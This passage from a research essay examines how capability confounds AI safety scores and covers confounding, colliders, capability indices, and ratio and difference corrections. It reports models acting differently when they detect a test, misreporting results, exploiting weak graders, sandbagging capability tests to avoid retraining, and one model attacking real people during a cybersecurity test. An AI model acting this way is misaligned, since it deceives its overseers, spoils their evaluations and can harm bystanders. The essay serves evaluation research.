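| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | Judge fixed, others retrained for each model | 13 versions of two similar models | Belief stated in its reasoning |
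| Hopkins and colleagues, prompted detectors | Changes with the judged model | Several sizes and families | Neutral question, then review by GPT-5 |

A model's answers about its own lies depend on its honesty as well as its ability to recognise lies, since a model that says "no" may have missed the lie or may be lying again. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, models of every size did better when the question was about another AI. Their self-reports therefore probably understate how well they can recognise lies, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

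Training didn't produce a general lie detector either. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to recognise lies, which raised the area under the curve from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model. Cooney and colleagues also report that detectors performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark with both instructed and trained lies. They add that most earlier evidence came from models no stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, so it is hard to tell how such results depend on capability.

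### Models that recognise tests

A capable model may also recognize when it is being tested for deception. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real use. Larger, newer models generally found them unconvincing, and most models found real developers' prompts much more plausible. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have led the model to this guess, so the result doesn't prove that it would have recognized the test without being asked.

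Still, this could affect the lie rates on MASK. In one scenario, the model plays a guard who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance and stage directions about snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count the assurance as a lie, but writing dialogue for a lying character isn't lying. If capable models are more likely to treat such prompts as fiction, that may be another reason they seem less honest on MASK.

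More often, people worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. But a model could recognise a test and still behave normally, so cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested.

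A model that lies less when it recognises a test can get a better safety score just by recognising more tests. Suppose two generations of a model both lie in 5% of the tests they recognise and 30% of those they don't. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so it lies in 25% of all tests (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%). The newer one recognises 90%, so it lies in 7.5%. Anyone comparing these scores would think the developer had removed most of the lying, but both models would lie equally often to users they believed were real.

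Recognising tests is a capability that raises *b* in the score equation from the first section. Controlling for general capability may not remove the effect of test recognition, because two models with the same score on a knowledge test may differ in how well they recognise tests and in how they respond.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It measured how often two Anthropic models took an illegitimate shortcut in a task designed to tempt them, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

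| Runs with a shortcut | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The newer model cheats less in both conditions, but its advantage doubles when it is told about the test. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But peralice found Fable 5.2 misreporting the numbers in its own code, and thinks it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

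Anthropic's figures show that recognising a test affects choices more often in newer models. According to cheema, Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated tests using tools that read a model's internal states. It found that in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

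A model's belief that its situation is simulated can make it look either safer or more dangerous in tests than it would be in ordinary use. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to do harm, so its test results could exaggerate the danger.

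But mistaken beliefs about the test don't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. Adding a line about testing, as peralice did, can't fully settle such a dispute. If a model already suspects a test, the line may not change its behaviour, and testers then couldn't tell it apart from a model that doesn't care whether it is being tested. Testers would also need situations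 that the model believes are real, and these become harder to build as models get better at spotting tests.

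## Which capability should be controlled for, and when should none be?

Capability can raise or lower scores for refusal, self-knowledge and honesty, but that doesn't always make it something to remove. It depends on the claim that the score has to support. People use safety scores to argue about at least four things:

- how much harm a particular model would do;
- whether one model is more restrained than another that is equally able;
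- whether a technique made a model safer;
- whether a safety problem will persist as models improve.

### From the claim to the correction

An estimate of harm should not control for capability, as models A and B from the first section show. Out of 100 harmful tasks, A attempts 60 and completes 12, while B attempts 20 and completes 18. A company that chose B because it attempts fewer harmful tasks would end up with six more of them completed.

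Capability matters even more if someone removes the safeguards, for example by jailbreaking a model or retraining one whose weights are public. If A and B then attempted every task with the same skill as before, A would complete 20 and B would complete 90. B's restraint would no longer protect anyone, so a score that measured only restraint would not help in judging this risk.

A claim about restraint, such as that model B is better behaved than model A, does need to be corrected for capability. Counting attempts does this without any statistics, but it isn't always possible. For instance, testers can't count the lies that a weak model would tell if it knew more.

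To find out whether a technique worked, a tester can compare the same model before and after applying it. This controls for the model's original capability, but the technique may change capability too. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 90% of those. After safety training, it attempts 40 and completes 50% of those, so completed tasks fall from 54 to 20.

If the question is whether the model now does less harm, the relevant figure is the whole fall of 34 tasks, from 54 to 20. The share due to restraint depends on the order of the calculation. Reducing the attempts first takes the total from 54 to 36, which attributes 18 tasks to restraint. Reducing the completion rate first takes the total from 54 to 30, so restraint accounts for only the remaining fall of 10. The rest of the 34 is due to lost skill, and the developer should check whether the model has also become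 worse at harmless work.

Forecasts of how a safety property will change as models improve should not control for capability. To predict whether sycophancy will fade, for example, we need to know how it varies with capability, and controlling for capability removes that relationship. The capability correlations of Ren and colleagues are most useful for this kind of forecast.

Researchers could be making either of two forecasts, though. The first is what will happen if developers scale their models up and do nothing else about the problem, which requires comparing models that differ in scale but not in safety training. The second is what will happen if developers carry on as they have been, so the trend should include their growing safety efforts. Wang and colleagues found opposite trends among Anthropic and Qwen models, which suggests that either forecast may hold for one developer and fail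 for another.

### Four reasons for a correlation

The right correction also depends on why capability and the safety score move together.

Sometimes capability and propensity both directly affect a model's score. In AgentHarm, for example, completing a harmful task takes both willingness and skill. Adjusting for capability helps isolate willingness, but it makes the score a worse estimate of the damage a model could do.

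Capability and safety can also have a common cause, such as release date, if newer models are both more capable and better trained to be safe. Suppose a test measures honesty perfectly, and each year developers add 10 points of capability and, through separate work, 8 points of honesty. A regression of honesty on capability then has a slope of 0.8, and typical models from 2023 and 2026 both have a residual of zero, even though the 2026 model is 24 points more honest.

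In this case, adjusting for capability removes real progress in honesty. Someone who wants to know whether capability itself makes models honest should adjust for the common cause instead, for example by comparing large and small models that one developer released in the same year with the same safety training.

A third possibility is that capability changes the safety property. For example, a new training method might improve a model's understanding, which in turn reduces over-refusal. Statisticians would call capability a mediator in this case, and adjusting for it would remove part of the method's benefit. Adjusting is appropriate only for measuring differential safety progress, the improvement beyond what greater capability alone brings.

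Any of these three explanations could produce a correlation of 0.8, so correlations can't distinguish between them, but experiments can help. For example, if a model fails both a harmful task and its harmless counterpart without refusing either, it probably lacks the skill.

The way models are selected for a panel can also create a correlation between capability and safety. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, 25 for each combination of strong or weak and safe or unsafe, so capability and safety are unrelated. It releases all except the 25 that are weak and unsafe. Among the released models, all 25 weak ones are safe, but only 25 of the 50 strong ones are.

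Statisticians call release a collider here, because capability and safety both affect it. Someone who studies only released models would conclude that capability makes models less safe. Adjusting for capability increases the error, because a strong safe model then scores above its expected 50% while a weak safe model only matches its expected score, although both are equally safe. Including unreleased models fixes the problem.

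A capability index can be a collider too. For example, a model's Chatbot Arena rating comes from users' votes, so it probably depends on the model's manner and willingness to answer as well as its skill. If two models have the same rating, the one that refuses more often is probably more skilled, because something must offset the votes it loses by refusing. Adjusting for the rating can therefore create a correlation between refusal and skill that wasn't there before.

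### Lord's paradox

Two reasonable ways of adjusting for capability can give conflicting answers. The psychologist Frederic Lord described the general problem in *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (1967). In his example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effect of its dining halls. The men's average weight stays the same, and so does the women's. One statistician concludes that the diet did not affect men and women differently. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men ended the year heavier.

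The same thing can happen with honesty. Suppose developers K and L each have three models. A tester measures how often each model answers correctly when asked neutral questions and when pressured to lie.

| Model | Right when neutral | Right under pressure | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| K2 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| K3 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| L1 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| L2 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
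| L3 | 80% | 65% | 15 |

L's models look more honest than K's when neutral accuracy is controlled for, but equally honest when judged by the average drop under pressure, which is 10 points for both developers. K3 and L1 are equally accurate on neutral questions, and L1 scores 10 points higher under pressure. A regression that includes the developer gives the same 10-point difference. Within each developer's models, every extra point of neutral accuracy goes with half a point more under pressure. L's models average 20 points more than K's on both measures, so knowledge accounts for only 10 of the 20 points under pressure (0.5 × 20), and the other 10 count as greater honesty.

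Both calculations are correct, but the table can't show whether K3 and L1 really know the same amount. If they do, L1 is more honest, and the average drop hides this. K's models usually know less than L's, though, so K3 may have been lucky on the neutral questions and L1 unlucky. K3 would then know less than L1, and some of its wrong answers under pressure would come from ignorance rather than lying.

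Lord concluded that no statistical procedure can be relied on to correct for preexisting differences between groups. In *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance* (2001), Gregory Miller and Jean Chapman made a similar argument against psychologists who try to "control for" real differences between, say, patients and healthy people. If the difference is part of what makes the groups what they are, removing it may leave a comparison between groups that don't exist. Perhaps L trains its models on carefully checked text, which makes them both knowledgeable and honest. L would then have to train a model differently for it to know as little as K's, and nobody knows how honest that model would be.

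Miller and Chapman did not object to adjusting for chance differences between randomly assigned groups. A developer could create such groups by starting several training runs from the same base model and randomly assigning each to the old or the new safety method. Any difference in capability before the safety training would then be due to chance, and adjusting for it would make the comparison more precise. Adjusting for capability measured after the training is riskier because it could be a mediator.

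### Choosing a capability index

A good index for a claim about restraint captures the abilities that affect the safety score, but not the safety property itself.

Ability on closely matched harmless tasks is often the best capability to control for. Emailing a consulate about a lost passport takes much the same skill with tools as ordering a fake one, and a knowledge test might not measure that skill at all. The main danger is that an overcautious model refuses the harmless tasks too. Its refusals are then counted as inability, and the correction removes credit it deserves for restraint. Testers can reduce this problem by recording refusals of the harmless tasks separately from failed attempts.

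Many studies use general benchmarks instead, either alone or in a composite such as the principal-component index of Ren and colleagues. A composite depends less on the quirks of any one test, but it still depends on which tests are included. Tests also become less useful for distinguishing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

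A saturated test hides differences between strong models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index based on many benchmarks, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4o scores 2.3 points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU and 2.6 points higher on this index. GPT-4.1 scores only 1.5 points higher than GPT-4o on MMLU, but about 8.7 points higher on the index. A tester who controlled for MMLU would treat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as almost equally capable, and could mistake the effects of their remaining difference in capability for a difference in safety.

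The method behind Epoch AI's index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

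WinoGrande, a test of common sense, sets the scale with *D* = 0 and α = 1. GPT-4 has a *C* of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a harder benchmark with *D* = 2.1 and α = 3, it would predict 18% and 84%. The scale can therefore use easy benchmarks to separate weak models and hard ones to separate strong models. The models don't all have to take the same tests. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

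The weakness is that *C* is a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a safety test had models write malware and counted completed attacks, adjusting for *C* would leave some of the Claude models' extra coding skill in the result, making them look less restrained than they are.

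Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, can be controlled for without running a test. It worked about as well as the benchmark index for Ren and colleagues, but it measures the resources used in training rather than the resulting capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capability. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

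Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. Their central estimate implies that *C* rises by about 0.3 a year even if compute stays fixed, compared with 0.55 a year for the best models. Two models trained with the same compute but released two years apart would then differ by about 0.6, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Compute is therefore a reasonable control within a model family that shares a training recipe, but a poor one for comparing models from different years.

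Another measure is a model's perplexity on text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models this way. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next.

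*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The loss is an attractive measure for safety research partly because developers can measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning (training by reward), which Kaplan says also teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Safety work done during reinforcement learning can't change the earlier loss, so adjusting for the loss doesn't remove any of that work's effect.

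But the loss also misses the skills that reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports Kaplan's example that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. A comparison of how these models behave as agents that adjusted only for loss would fail to control for much of the difference in their skills.

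How much the adjustment removes also depends on when the models were released. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Controlling for loss would therefore remove very little from a panel of OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025, and perhaps a lot from a panel of newer ones.

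Comparisons between developers are harder still. The loss depends on the test text, which for OpenAI is its own private code, and on how a model divides text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens can have a higher loss even if it predicts the whole text equally well, because each token is harder to predict. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He suggests tracking other abilities as well as loss, including a model's ability to evade monitoring. That ability may affect a deception score more than general knowledge does.

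### How capable is one model?

Even with a good index, a single model can have several capability scores, because many current models can reason at length before they answer, and more reasoning usually improves their results. Ho and colleagues therefore list some models with their settings, such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)".

| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | 135.4 to 141.0 |
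| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 142.7 to 147.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | 141.6 to 146.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |

These are separate releases, so their developers may have changed more than the amount of reasoning. Still, the 15-point gap between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 is about as much as the best reasoning models gain in a year.

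Measuring capability and safety in different settings can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a regression predicts 0.6 points more safety for each index point, and a model's safety score is 5 points higher than its index score without reasoning predicts. If the tester instead uses the model's index score with reasoning, which is 15 points higher, the predicted safety score rises by 9 points and the model's actual score is 4 points below it. A claim about restraint needs capability and safety scores from the same setting, with the same tools. For a claim about harm, the relevant setting is the most powerful one a malicious user could get. Loss doesn't help here because reasoning before answering doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports.

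A model may also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. Hopkins and colleagues found that models usually lied when they had an incentive to hide an ability.

Sandbagging on a capability test can make a deceptive model look safer after the correction than before. In the first section's table of five invented models, T scored 80 on capability and 73 on safety, one point above its predicted 72. If T deliberately scored only 60 on capability, the same regression line would predict a safety score of 60, and T's residual would rise from +1 to +13, the best of the five. Even if the line were refitted with T's false score, the residual would be about +10. On a safety test where stronger models usually score worse, sandbagging would make T look less safe, because the lower capability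 score would raise its predicted safety score.

The correction assumes that a capability score measures what a model can do when it tries, so it is least reliable for models that may hide their ability, which are the ones that most need testing. Compute and pretraining loss don't depend on the finished model's effort, so a capability score far below what they predict may mean the model is holding back. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that scores can also differ widely at the same loss when models are trying. A tester can check for hidden ability more directly by briefly training the model on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already, whereas a slow rise over thousands of examples may just mean it is learning.

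## Do ratios and differences remove the effect of capability?

The simplest way to correct a safety score for capability is to divide it by a capability baseline or subtract the baseline from it. A tester can do either for a single model, whereas regression needs a panel of models. But both corrections rely on strong assumptions about how the two scores are related. If those assumptions are false, the correction can introduce a new capability effect, often in the opposite direction.

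### When division is right

Dividing the safety score by the baseline removes the effect of capability if the two are proportional among models with the same propensity. On a graph of score against baseline, these models lie on a straight line through the origin, so a model with a baseline of zero also has a score of zero.

Models A and B from the first section meet this condition. Out of 100 harmful tasks, A completed 12 and B completed 18. Suppose the tester didn't record how many they attempted, but knows that A completes 20% of similar harmless tasks and B completes 90%. Dividing the harmful completions by these rates gives 12/0.2 = 60 and 18/0.9 = 20, which are the numbers of harmful tasks they attempted. This works because harm is the attempt rate times the completion rate, so a model with no skill does no harm. Subtracting the harmless completion percentages from the harmful ones gives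 −8 and −72, which don't measure anything useful.

Many safety scores aren't proportional to capability, though. For the five invented models in the first section, the regression line was safety = 24 + 0.6 × capability. It predicts a safety score of 48 at a capability of 40, and 72 at a capability of 80. Two models with these scores are both typical for their capability, but their ratios of safety to capability are 1.2 and 0.9, so the less capable one looks a third safer. The ratios differ because the line has an intercept of 24, the safety score it predicts at zero capability.

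Subtraction also favours the weaker model here, with differences of +8 and −8. The differences would be equal only if the line had a slope of 1, so that each extra point of capability came with one extra point of safety.

Biologists have the same problem when they divide a mouse's heart weight by its body weight to adjust for body size. *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis* (Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of more than 25,000 mice, the two weights were at most weakly correlated among mice of the same age and sex, so they were far from proportional. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups average 35 and 30 on one measurement, and both average 80 on a second, unrelated measurement. Dividing the second measurement by the first gives averages of about 2.3 and 2.7, a difference that comes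 entirely from the denominator.

One possible fix is to subtract the intercept before dividing. *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength* describes this method and notes that researchers disagree about whether it removes the ratio's link with the denominator. The method works for the two typical models above, since (48 − 24)/40 and (72 − 24)/80 are both 0.6. But the tester has to run a regression to find the intercept, which removes the main advantage of a ratio. Errors in the numerator also change the ratio more for weak models, because a two-point error changes it by 0.05 at a capability of 40 and by only 0.025 at 80.

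### Correlations created by the correction

Dividing two unrelated scores by the same baseline can make them look related. Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts how he showed that if three unrelated quantities *x*, *y* and *z* vary by the same percentage, *x*/*z* and *y*/*z* have a correlation of about 0.5. An old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the example of grouping measurements of three bones at random. Dividing two of the bones' lengths by the third still produces correlated ratios.

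Taking logarithms explains the 0.5. The logarithm of *x*/*z* is log *x* − log *z*, and the logarithm of *y*/*z* is log *y* − log *z*, so both contain log *z*. If log *x*, log *y* and log *z* have the same variance, log *z* accounts for half of the variance of each ratio's logarithm, so the correlation is 0.5. If *z* varies more than *x* and *y*, the correlation is higher.

Suppose a tester has eight models, one for each combination of honesty score (40 or 60), refusal score (40 or 60), and capability score (40 or 80), so the three scores are uncorrelated. The tester then corrects both safety scores for capability.

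| | Correlation between honesty and refusal | Correlation between honesty and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0 |
| Both safety scores divided by capability | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| Capability subtracted from both safety scores | 0.80 | −0.89 |

The ratios are 1 or 1.5 for the four weaker models and 0.5 or 0.75 for the four stronger ones, only because the stronger models' denominator is twice as large. Someone who saw only these corrected scores might wrongly conclude that honesty and refusal reflect a single underlying trait, and that this trait gets worse as models become more capable.

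*A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* points out that this can happen only when the denominator varies. If all the models had a capability of 60, dividing by 60 would only change the units. So the problem is worst in panels with a wide range of capability, which also seem to need a correction most.

Subtraction causes similar problems. *Recovery after stroke* gives a formula for the correlation between a baseline *X* and the difference *Y* − *X*:

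correlation = (*r*σ<sub>Y</sub> − σ<sub>X</sub>)/√(σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>X</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>X</sub>σ<sub>Y</sub>)

Here *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, and σ<sub>X</sub> and σ<sub>Y</sub> are their standard deviations. The correlation between *X* and *Y* − *X* is zero only if *r*σ<sub>Y</sub> = σ<sub>X</sub>, that is, if the regression of *Y* on *X* has a slope of 1. In the example with eight models, *r* is 0, σ<sub>Y</sub> is 10 and σ<sub>X</sub> is 20, so the correlation is −20/√500, or −0.89.

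Kronmal (1993) argued in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* that ratios can also lead to false conclusions in regressions, and recommended against using them there. For example, a developer might regress the ratio of honesty to capability on whether each model had a new kind of honesty training. *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions* explains that the estimated effect then mixes changes in the numerator with changes in the denominator. If the training leaves honesty at 60 but lowers capability from 80 to 64, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The developer would report a 25% improvement in honesty relative to capability, although the training only made the model less capable.

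The algebra reveals a second problem. If the regression is honesty/capability = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × training, multiplying both sides by capability gives

honesty = *b*₀ × capability + *b*₁ × training × capability

This equation has no intercept, so it predicts zero honesty at zero capability. It also assumes that training adds twice as many points of honesty to a model with twice the capability. A developer could make these assumptions deliberately, but few people who divide by a baseline realise they are making them.

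### Denominators near zero

Even when a ratio is the right correction, it can be too noisy to use. Suppose a weak model completes 3 of 100 harmful tasks and 2 of 50 harmless ones. It completed 4% of the harmless tasks, so the estimated number of harmful tasks it attempted is 3/0.04 = 75. If it had completed one more harmless task, the estimate would have been 50. If it had completed one fewer, the estimate would have been 150, which is impossible because there were only 100 harmful tasks. If it had completed none, the estimate would have been undefined.

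Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if the error in the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no true mean or variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. In the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more precise than a single ratio.

Ordinary confidence intervals can hide this. Fieller's theorem gives a finite interval for a ratio only if the denominator is significantly different from zero. Otherwise the interval is unbounded and may include every possible value. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite intervals can be badly wrong. If we drop the models with unbounded intervals, the remaining intervals may contain the true value much less often than their stated confidence level implies.

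A ratio is therefore least reliable for weak models, whose safety scores most need correcting because a weak model can look safe just by failing.

### Corrupted images and the choice of scale

Machine learning researchers met a version of this problem before they had chatbots to test. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich measured how well image classifiers coped with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clear images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, so they also reported a relative corruption error:

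relative corruption error = (model's corrupted error − model's clean error)/(AlexNet's corrupted error − AlexNet's clean error)

Suppose the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, rises from 40% on clear images to 80% on corrupted ones, while a newer model's rises from 25% to 65%. The newer model makes about a fifth fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but both error rates rise by 40 points, so its relative corruption error is 40/40 = 1, and by this measure it is no more robust than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested real classifiers and found that later networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but their relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet.

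The formula is a difference measure, even though it contains a division. Every model has the same denominator for a given type of corruption, so dividing only rescales the results and can't create the spurious correlations described above. The correction comes from subtracting the clean error, which assumes that corruption raises the error of equally robust models by the same number of percentage points.

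It is hard to say whether that assumption is right. Two invented classifiers show how much depends on it.

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clear images | 5% | 60% |
| Error on corrupted images | 25% | 80% |
| Rise in error | 20 points | 20 points |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 5 | 1.33 |
| Corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.79 | 0.50 |

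The two classifiers are equally robust if one subtracts errors. The strong classifier is much more fragile if one divides errors, and more robust if one divides accuracies. These rows all describe the same classifier behaviour. A safety score has the same ambiguity, because a tester could divide either the share of safe answers or the share of unsafe answers by a baseline, and the two ratios might rank models differently.

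Floors and ceilings also distort ratios and differences. A classifier that gets every clear image wrong can't get any worse, so its error doesn't rise and it looks perfectly robust. Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as the share of baseline accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. On four-option questions, a model reduced to guessing would still get 25% right, so the highest possible tax would be about 72% for a model with a baseline of 90%, but only 50% for a model with a baseline of 50%.

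### M-ratio and M-diff

Psychologists who study self-knowledge have the best-developed correction of this kind. Measures based on the type-2 ROC curve rise with type-1 performance, as an earlier section explained. Their correction puts type-2 sensitivity and type-1 performance on the same scale and compares them.

The statistic *d*′ measures type-1 performance. Suppose a model has to classify sentences as positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive sentences positive, which is its hit rate, and 16% of the negative ones positive, which is its false alarm rate. In standard normal units, these rates are +1 and −1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a *d*′ of 2. For a model that doesn't favour either answer, a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a *d*′ of 2.5 to 89%.

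The same scale can describe how informative the model's confidence is. The tester counts how often each confidence rating goes with a right or a wrong answer, then finds the *d*′ at which an ideal observer would be most likely to produce those counts. This is called meta-*d*′. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, credit it to the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau and describe it as a major advance, because researchers can compare it directly with *d*′. They can do so in two ways:

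M-ratio = meta-*d*′/*d*′

M-diff = meta-*d*′ − *d*′

M-ratio and M-diff both measure metacognitive efficiency, which is type-2 sensitivity relative to what type-1 performance makes possible. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 and an M-diff of 0. For any other observer, the two measures can disagree.

| | *d*′ | meta-*d*′ | M-ratio | M-diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
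| Stronger model | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Weaker model, random confidence | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Stronger model, random confidence | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The first two models are equally efficient by M-ratio, but the stronger one looks worse by M-diff. The last two rows show why M-ratio is more plausible. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) gives the example of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. This person has no insight into their answers, so their meta-*d*′ is zero however good they are at the task. Their M-diff is then −*d*′, which falls as they improve.

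Theory also supports dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′. Someone who is purely guessing has no evidence to base their confidence on, so meta-*d*′ should be zero when *d*′ is zero, as proportionality requires. No similar theory predicts how honest or cautious an ideal model with a given capability would be, so the success of M-ratio is little reason to divide an honesty score by an MMLU score.

### How well the corrections work in people

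A relationship that passes through the origin can still be curved, so Guggenmos tested whether the corrections remove the effect of performance. He used data from the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments with 6,912 participants in total, though the main analyses excluded people with very low *d*′. For each one-point rise in *d*′, M-diff fell by 0.17 and M-ratio by 0.08. At that rate, a person with a *d*′ of 2.5 would have an M-ratio 0.12 lower than a person with a *d*′ of 1.0. This effect is small but large enough to matter when comparing a weak model with a strong one.

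If someone's *d*′ comes out too high by chance, their M-ratio comes out too low, because *d*′ is its denominator. This would make the two negatively correlated even if performance had no effect. To avoid this when testing the correction, Guggenmos split each person's answers into two halves and calculated *d*′ from one and the M-ratio from the other. Anyone correlating a corrected safety score with capability could similarly measure capability on two separate sets of questions, using one to correct the score and the other for the correlation.

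Rahnev tested 17 measures, including ratio and difference versions of five common ones. For each measure other than meta-*d*′, the baseline was the value an ideal observer with the same *d*′ would get. The table compares people's scores on easy and hard versions of the same tasks, averaged over three data sets. The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and a measure independent of performance would score 0.

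| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-*d*′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Rank correlation between confidence and accuracy | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Pearson correlation between confidence and accuracy | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

Ratios and differences both remove most of the effect of capability, but they overcorrect, so all ten corrected measures fall as the task gets easier. Differences overcorrect more, and Rahnev advises against using them to correct for performance.

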